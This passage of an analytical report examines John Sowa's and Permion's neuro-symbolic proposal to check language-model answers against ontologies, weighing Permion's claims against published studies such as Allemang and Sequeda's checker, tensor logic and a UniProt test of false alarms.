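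Majumdar's slides list compliance with two international standards, Common Logic and Prolog. Prolog is a programming language in which a program consists of facts and if-then rules, and running the program means searching for a proof. Prolog is a practical choice, but it can express less than Common Logic. For example, "Every account is a savings account or a current account" has no direct equivalent as a Prolog rule. Prolog's usual "not" also means only that the search found no proof. If a program used it to check the invented precedent Hale v. Northern Air against a register and found no entry, it would answer "no" instead of "unknown", even if the register were incomplete. Permion's engineers could program around both problems, but Majumdar doesn't say in the slides whether they have.

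In August 2026 Majumdar referred forum members to a talk on tensor logic for a better view of Permion's approach. Tensor logic expresses neural networks and logical rules in the same kind of equation, so Permion's neural and symbolic parts may be less separate than Sowa's description suggests.

### Leidos and the intelligence agencies

Permion's public business is mostly with the US government and its contractors. In 2023 it began a collaboration with Leidos, a large American technology contractor. CIO Influence's *Leidos and Permion Unveil Edge-to-Cloud Trustworthy AI Solutions* quotes Leidos's Robert Franceschini calling Permion's technology "impressive". Leidos expected to use XVM in its products. The companies were also developing and testing a system for decision support and prediction based on OSIRIS, Permion's intelligence-gathering software. The announcement describes plans and includes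 no test results.

In February 2025 Permion announced that XVM and DSME were available in the Amazon Web Services marketplace for US intelligence agencies, a catalogue from which the agencies can buy and install software. The announcement names no agency that had bought or installed them, possibly because of secrecy. Majumdar's slides mention US government contracts and earlier work for intelligence and defence customers, again without names.

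### The laptop demonstration

Majumdar demonstrated Permion's software at the Ontolog Forum on June 3, 2026. The most detailed written account is Stakelum's review, which Sowa called "quite accurate". Sowa says Stakelum has no connection with Permion, but Stakelum wants the company to adopt the Symbol Grounding Framework, which he promotes.

According to Stakelum, Majumdar used a 2021 MacBook Pro with an M1 Max chip and 64 gigabytes of memory. The software took in 100 web documents and selected the relevant ones with a ranking method derived from TextRank, which scores pieces of text by their links to other pieces. Twelve language-model agents then contributed to a threat assessment with citations. A logic engine controlled the agents, which didn't guess when they couldn't answer.

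The engine uses definite clause grammars, which are Prolog rules for what may appear where in a text. Permion's version also restricts the type of thing that can fill each place. A rule like this would reject a sentence in which a rock chases something, but not a false sentence whose terms are all of the right type.

Stakelum reports a speed of 9,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second with "no GPU". The M1 Max has a built-in graphics processor, so he presumably means no separate one. The speed is surprisingly high, because an M1 Max can read about 400 gigabytes of memory a second and a typical model reads all its weights to generate each token. A 4-gigabyte model could therefore generate about 100 tokens a second, or 1,200 if twelve agents shared it. Either the models were very small or, more likely, the 9,000 includes input tokens, which are much faster to process than output tokens.

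Nanjangud Narendra asked in the chat, which Ontolog Forum published, whether the demonstration used conceptual graphs, Sowa's own notation, and if so, how. Simon Polovina later asked to see them. Nobody answered either question in writing, though Majumdar may have answered aloud. According to the abstract, Permion's language models translate conceptual graphs to and from English.

Majumdar doesn't seem to think the notation matters much. In August he asked "who cares" whether code uses RDF, conceptual graphs or raw binary, as long as it solves the problem. Kingsley Idehen, whose company OpenLink sells an RDF database, replied to Sowa that his own RDF-based agents run on a laptop much like Majumdar's. Nobody has published a comparison of the two systems on the same documents. The demonstration is good evidence that Permion has working software that runs on modest hardware, but it doesn't show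 whether the software works because of conceptual graphs, or how many statements in the threat assessment were true.

### The G7 award

Sowa (2026) wrote in *AI Grand Challenge Awards* in March that Permion had won one of the AI Grand Challenges for the G7 countries and the EU. By August he was writing that Permion had beaten "all the big guys" and was the only US company to win.

The official account, Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Innovators Selected to Receive G7 GovAI Grand Challenge Funding* (2026), is more modest. It reports that a panel of AI experts selected seven of over 100 submissions for up to C$10,000 each. One of the seven was for "assisting human subject matter expertise for analytic tasks", which sounds very much like DSME. The release doesn't name the recipients or the unsuccessful entrants, so it can't confirm Permion's place or show whether any big companies took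 part.

Three of the government's grant records name recipients, and none of them is Permion. Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *G7 AI Rapid Solutions Labs* (2026) records C$10,000 for Akemi Izuko of Edmonton. Two other records with the same title are for Zhiqian Huang in Britain and Wolfram Bopp in Munich. One of the other four proposals could still be Permion's, and Sowa's statement is probably true.

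Even so, the award is little evidence of accuracy. According to the Government of Canada's *G7 GovAI Grand Challenge*, entrants had two weeks to develop a solution to one of four public-sector problems, and the money was to support their proposals. The University of Alberta's *UAlberta Computing Science Students Win G7 GovAI Challenge* (2026) reports that Izuko was one of three graduate students whose tool for filling in government forms won the under-29 category. The panel evidently liked Permion's proposal, if it was the one about subject matter expertise, but the release gives no measurement of how often any system was right.

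### "Zero-Hallucination"

Majumdar's 2024 slides list "Zero-Hallucination" among XVM's features. He had made the same claim in the 2023 chat, where he offered screenshots comparing Permion's results with other people's. Neither the slides nor Permion's 2025 announcement includes an accuracy test, and no independent test of the claim seems to be public.

The promise in the abstract of the 2023 talk is narrower. It is that all results are "guaranteed to be consistent with that ontology". A good prover could ensure this, at least if the translation into logic is right. But a claim can be consistent with an ontology and still be false, like the citation of Hale v. Northern Air.

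One small sample of Permion's output is public. In August 2026 Majumdar posted a critique of RDF that he labelled as the work of several AI models at Permion, and Sowa praised it as an example of how Permion improves on language models. It includes the false claim that basic RDF has no built-in way to express "there exists". RDF has blank nodes, which stand for things without naming them, so a triple can express that there is a cat without identifying which cat. Majumdar didn't mention whether the text had gone through the symbolic checker, and a single error can't establish an error rate. But the RDF standard is public and exact, so a checker with the right ontology ought to catch this sort of mistake.

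## How the proposal compares with other neuro-symbolic work

Neuro-symbolic AI combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. Several other groups work on it, and some have published the kind of accuracy test that Permion hasn't. The designs differ mainly in how they use logic. In Sowa's proposal, logic checks a language model's finished output. In other designs, a logic system does the reasoning and queries a model for facts, or the logic and the neural network form a single calculation.

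### Amazon's checker

Amazon sells something close to Sowa's checker. Its Automated Reasoning checks validate text against policies the customer defines, according to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*. A language model first translates the written policy into a formal language, as *VERAFI* (2025), a paper on AI agents for finance, explains. A solver, a program that checks whether formal statements can all be true together, can then test answers against the translated policy. For example, an airline could supply its refund policy and stop a chatbot from promising refunds the policy rules out.

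This saves the customer from writing an ontology by hand, but a language model helps produce both the rules and the answers, so the same mistake can appear in both.

Amazon advertises that its Automated Reasoning checks detect correct responses with "up to 99% accuracy", both in *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (AWS, 2025) and in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (AWS, 2026). No independent test seems to be public. The figure is a best case, and Sowa considers even 99% accuracy unacceptable for banks.

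### Logic that consults a language model

Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2025), in *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, put the logic in charge. When their program needs to know whether a simple statement is true, it asks a language model two separate questions: can it verify the statement, and can it refute it? The answers combine like this:

```
verified, not refuted     true
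refuted, not verified     false
both                      contradictory
neither                   unknown
```

A model could neither confirm nor refute the statement that America was discovered in 1492, because people disagree about who discovered it. If a model both confirmed and refuted a statement, an ordinary prover could use the contradiction to prove anything, so Allen and colleagues use a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction doesn't spread to unrelated statements. They prove that the logic remains sound and complete, which guarantees the reasoning but not the accuracy of the model's verdicts.

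They tested the two questions on 800 question-and-answer pairs with six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old. Compared with asking "true or false?", the two questions raised the average score from about 0.60 to 0.67 out of 1. However, the program gave a definite verdict on only 54% of the pairs, and the score excludes the rest, so at least part of the gain probably comes from skipping hard pairs.

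In their medical example, the language model checked the knowledge base, the reverse of what Sowa proposes. From 228 statements about medicines, the program inferred 712 more, and the language model's objections exposed 92 contradictions. The faulty conclusions included that opioids aren't addictive and that beta-blockers are safe for people with asthma. A prover working alone would have accepted those conclusions because they followed from its premises.

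### Tensor logic

In *Tensor Logic* (2025), Pedro Domingos of the University of Washington proposes a programming language that would remove the boundary between logical rules and neural networks by writing both as equations over tensors, which are tables of numbers.

Suppose Alice is Bob's parent and Bob is Chris's. A table P can store this by putting 1 where x is a parent of y, and 0 everywhere else. The rule "x is a grandparent of z if x is a parent of some y, and y is a parent of z" then becomes:

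```
G[x,z] = Σy P[x,y] · P[y,z]
```

For Alice and Chris, the term for Bob is 1 × 1 and all the others are 0, so G is 1 and Alice is Chris's grandparent. (If two people connected x and z, the sum would be 2, but any total above zero counts as true.) A layer of a neural network does much the same arithmetic, except that training sets the numbers. According to *Tensor Logic* (Bochman, 2026), notes on a talk Domingos gave in April 2026, the language can import existing Prolog programs and train rules the same way as networks. Domingos claims that a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, needs only about a dozen equations.

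The equation performs exact deduction when the tables contain only ones and zeros. If training changes an entry to 0.9, the result is a guess, and Sowa would want something outside the system to test it.

### Sowa's favourite numbers

The figures Sowa cites for ontology checking come from questions about an insurance database. In *A Benchmark to Understand the Role of Knowledge Graphs*, Sequeda, Allemang and Jacob (2023) asked GPT-4 to answer these questions by writing database queries. It did far better when they presented the data as a knowledge graph, a network of facts described by an ontology. In *Increasing the LLM Accuracy for Question Answering*, Allemang and Sequeda (2024) then added ontology checking.

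Given the request "return all the policies that an agent sold", GPT-4 might write a query in which the policy sold the agent. The ontology requires the thing sold to be a policy, so the program rejects the query and sends GPT-4 an explanation in English. If GPT-4 fails to repair the query in three attempts, the answer is "unknown".

| GPT-4 with | Right | Unknown | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL database | 16.7% | – | 83.3% |
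| Knowledge graph | 54.2% | – | 45.8% |
| Knowledge graph, checker and repair | 72.55% | 8% | 19.44% |

This was a large improvement, but the check is narrower than the one Sowa proposes. The program tests the query, not the answer, so it looks for errors in translation, the job for which Sowa rates language models most highly. Sowa also described the system as using knowledge graphs that can support full first-order logic, but the checker has only six simple rules based on RDF Schema, a small vocabulary for describing RDF data, and two rules about the form of the output. Those last two, which accounted for 30% of rule invocations, flag queries that return an internal identifier instead of a readable name, which is annoying for the user but not false.

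Allemang and Sequeda don't report how often the checker rejected a correct query. It may have happened often, since only 42.88% of queries both passed the first check and gave the right answer, while the earlier study got 54.2% right without a checker.

### The insurance questions in 2026

Jason Ganz and Benoit Perigaud of dbt Labs reran 11 of the insurance questions in early 2026, 20 times each. They report in *Semantic Layer vs. Text-to-SQL* (2026) that GPT-4 had answered 32.7% correctly by writing SQL in 2023, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex both reached 64.5%. So the models gained nearly as much in about two years as the knowledge graph had added in the original study, although the set-ups differed.

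They compared this with their company's product, the dbt Semantic Layer. A person first defines the quantities a business cares about and how its tables connect. The language model then only picks from these definitions, and ordinary software writes the query. On the original tables, both models answered eight of the 11 questions correctly every time, and the software returned an error for the other three because it couldn't connect the necessary tables. A language model then wrote three more table definitions. With these, Sonnet's accuracy was 98.2% and GPT-5.3 Codex's was 100%. When the models wrote SQL directly on the improved tables, their accuracy was 90.0% and 84.1%, respectively.

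Dbt Labs sells the winning method, and 11 questions is a small sample. Even so, the result is good evidence that a formal description of the data was still useful with the models of early 2026. The software prevents bad queries instead of detecting them, so the result isn't evidence for checking. The model can also still pick the wrong definition, in which case the software will write a valid query that calculates the wrong quantity.

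### False alarms

In October 2026, Orzechowski, Tawfiq and Kosciolek published a much more direct test of Sowa's idea, *What Does an Ontology Catch?* They asked seven models 210 questions about UniProt, a public database of proteins, three times each, and ran several checkers on the roughly 3,400 answers that came with a checkable query. One checker used UniProt's published ontology, and another used an ontology that software had derived from the data. About 15.5% of the answers were wrong, so a checker that flagged answers at random would be right about 15.5% of the time.

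| Checker | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published ontology | 18.9% | 16.8% | 17.1% |
| Ontology derived from the data | 8.2% | 3.5% | 29.9% |
| Allemang and Sequeda's six ontology rules | 34.8% | 22.1% | 22.3% |
| Language model as judge | 40.3% | 16.2% | 31.3% |

The published ontology did hardly better than chance. It raised about 580 flags, and about 480 of them were on right answers. (With their two output rules included, Allemang and Sequeda's checker flagged 90% of the right answers, presumably because the UniProt questions asked for identifiers.)

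When the models got a second try at answers flagged using the published ontology, they corrected 28 wrong answers but made five right ones wrong. No model gained more than one percentage point. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was already right 95.6% of the time and gained 0.3 points. These gains are much smaller than the 18 points in Allemang and Sequeda's study, though the databases differ, and the models here could already run queries and look at the results before answering.

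Errors in the ontology caused many of the false alarms. For example, it declares that one property takes decimal values, but all 139 values in the database are whole numbers. On a private database of nearly a billion triples, the owner's ontology caused the checker to flag 56% to 73% of the correct answers, depending on the model. After an expert spent three hours matching the ontology's terms to the names in the data, the false alarms increased.

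Sowa could fairly object that the checker flags any query that uses a term the ontology doesn't declare, whereas his three-way test would answer "unknown". His test would turn many false rejections into "unknown", but it wouldn't give the user the right answer or catch any more errors.

Some results on harder questions written by people are more favorable to Sowa's proposal. Sonnet answered only 11.8% of the UniProt questions correctly. Checking against the published ontology flagged 34.3% of Sonnet's wrong answers and 11.7% of its right ones, which is clearly better than chance. On similar questions about Rhea, a database of chemical reactions, the check was no better than chance.

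In May 2024 Sowa wrote that more and better ontology and reasoning should turn the remaining 20% of wrong answers in Allemang and Sequeda's test into "I don't know". The UniProt study makes this look doubtful. Two annotators examined 64 wrong answers that no check had flagged, and found that almost none could have been detected from the query's structure, even with a correct ontology. Most of the queries followed the wrong connection through the data or applied the wrong filter. Orzechowski and colleagues illustrate the problem with the question "Who founded Dublin?" and a query that returns everyone born there. No ontology would flag this query, because it makes sense as a query even though it answers a different question.

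Catching that requires comparing the query with the question. A user could do this if the formal version were restated in plain English, as Sowa suggests. A language model can do it too. Acting as a judge, one detected all 41 deliberate changes of meaning that the researchers showed it. But when the models acted on the judge's objections to real answers, they made 83 right answers wrong and corrected only 40 wrong ones.

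### Gary Marcus and the word "hybrid"

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of relying on neural networks alone, supports Sowa's general idea. He spoke before Sowa in the February 2024 session, in a talk titled "No AGI (and no Trustworthy AI) without Neurosymbolic AI". As he left, he wrote in the chat, which Ontolog Forum published, that he was "very sympathetic to most of what John said!", but he didn't mention Permion.

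Six weeks later Sowa objected to the term "neuro-symbolic hybrid". He argued that a hybrid joins two distinct things, whereas all the processes in the mind and brain are integrated and coordinated by a central executive in the frontal lobes. He thought AI should treat a hybrid as an intermediate stage. Doug Foxvog replied that many brain processes run independently and that he had seen no evidence of an executive controlling them all. Sowa answered that a nearby town had managed a building project without a general contractor, and that the subcontractors got in each other's way and everybody ended up in court.

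That is a good argument for coordination, in brains or on building sites, but a weaker one for integration. A checker needs some independence from what it checks, as a bank's auditors do from its traders.

By June 2026 Sowa had accepted at least half of the term, and he titled the revised abstract he posted in Baclawski's thread "Neurosymbolic AI to check and verify LLMs". The abstract proposes "Large Graph Models", with their meaning defined in conceptual graphs, and says they would include language models as a special case. If so, the language model would be part of the same system as the logic, as in Domingos's design. Sowa said at the time that the article explaining this was unwritten and had no schedule.

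### The argument over RDF

In August 2026 Sowa set off an argument by calling OWL and triple stores obsolete for new systems. He compared a triple store to a spreadsheet with only three columns, for the row, the column heading and the value. It could hold the contents of any other spreadsheet, but it would be awkward. His stronger point is that reasoning needs a complete logic, which triples lack.

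Kingsley Idehen replied that other layers of the RDF toolset supply what triples lack. Named graphs label groups of triples, so a program can record where the triples came from. SHACL tests data against rules, such as that every claim must name exactly one policy. SPARQL, the query language, has "not" and "or" and can derive new triples from old ones. These tools cover a lot of practical checking, though they don't amount to a prover for full first-order logic. Idehen also posted live demonstrations by AI agents that work within RDF-based constraints, which show that such agents can run but don't measure how often they are right.

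Conceptual graphs need extra layers too. According to the AI-written critique of RDF that Majumdar posted and Sowa praised, they need "actors", which the Common Logic standard doesn't include, to represent how reasoning is carried out. Sowa also wrote that actors are necessary to link the logic to computation.

The word "obsolete" is also hard to reconcile with current uses of RDF. *Unrethinking the Semantic Web* mentions that an RDF system powers personal knowledge graphs on every Samsung Galaxy S25 phone. Allemang and Sequeda's checker, Sowa's own example of an ontology correcting a language model, runs on RDF and SPARQL.

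Majumdar took neither side, and even Simon Polovina accepted that working systems can use either. Language models wrote much of the argument, including a rebuttal by one of Idehen's agents. Polovina warned of "residual howlers" in his own paper, but nobody mentioned running any of the text through a symbolic checker.

### The argument over tensor logic

Majumdar posted a link that he presented as a better view of Permion's approach. It almost certainly led to Domingos's April talk at the ODSC conference, because Idehen published his agent's report on the link under the name "tensor-logic-domingos-odsc-2026".

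Sowa objected that the cited work treats logic based on language models as superior to sixty years of symbolic AI, and as a replacement for it. This describes tensor logic poorly, because Domingos takes his rules from logic programming, a central part of symbolic AI, and his equations can describe a language model without depending on one. Sowa would have a better case if he objected that tensor logic builds on Datalog, a simple relative of Prolog that can't express everything that first-order logic can, or that learned numbers bring back the uncertainty he wants to remove.

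Majumdar, Permion's chief executive, and Sowa, its best-known adviser, gave conflicting descriptions of the same technology. Majumdar is more likely to be right about the software because he is closer to its development. If its rules do contain learned numbers, Sowa's argument that deduction guarantees its conclusions wouldn't automatically apply to Permion's products.
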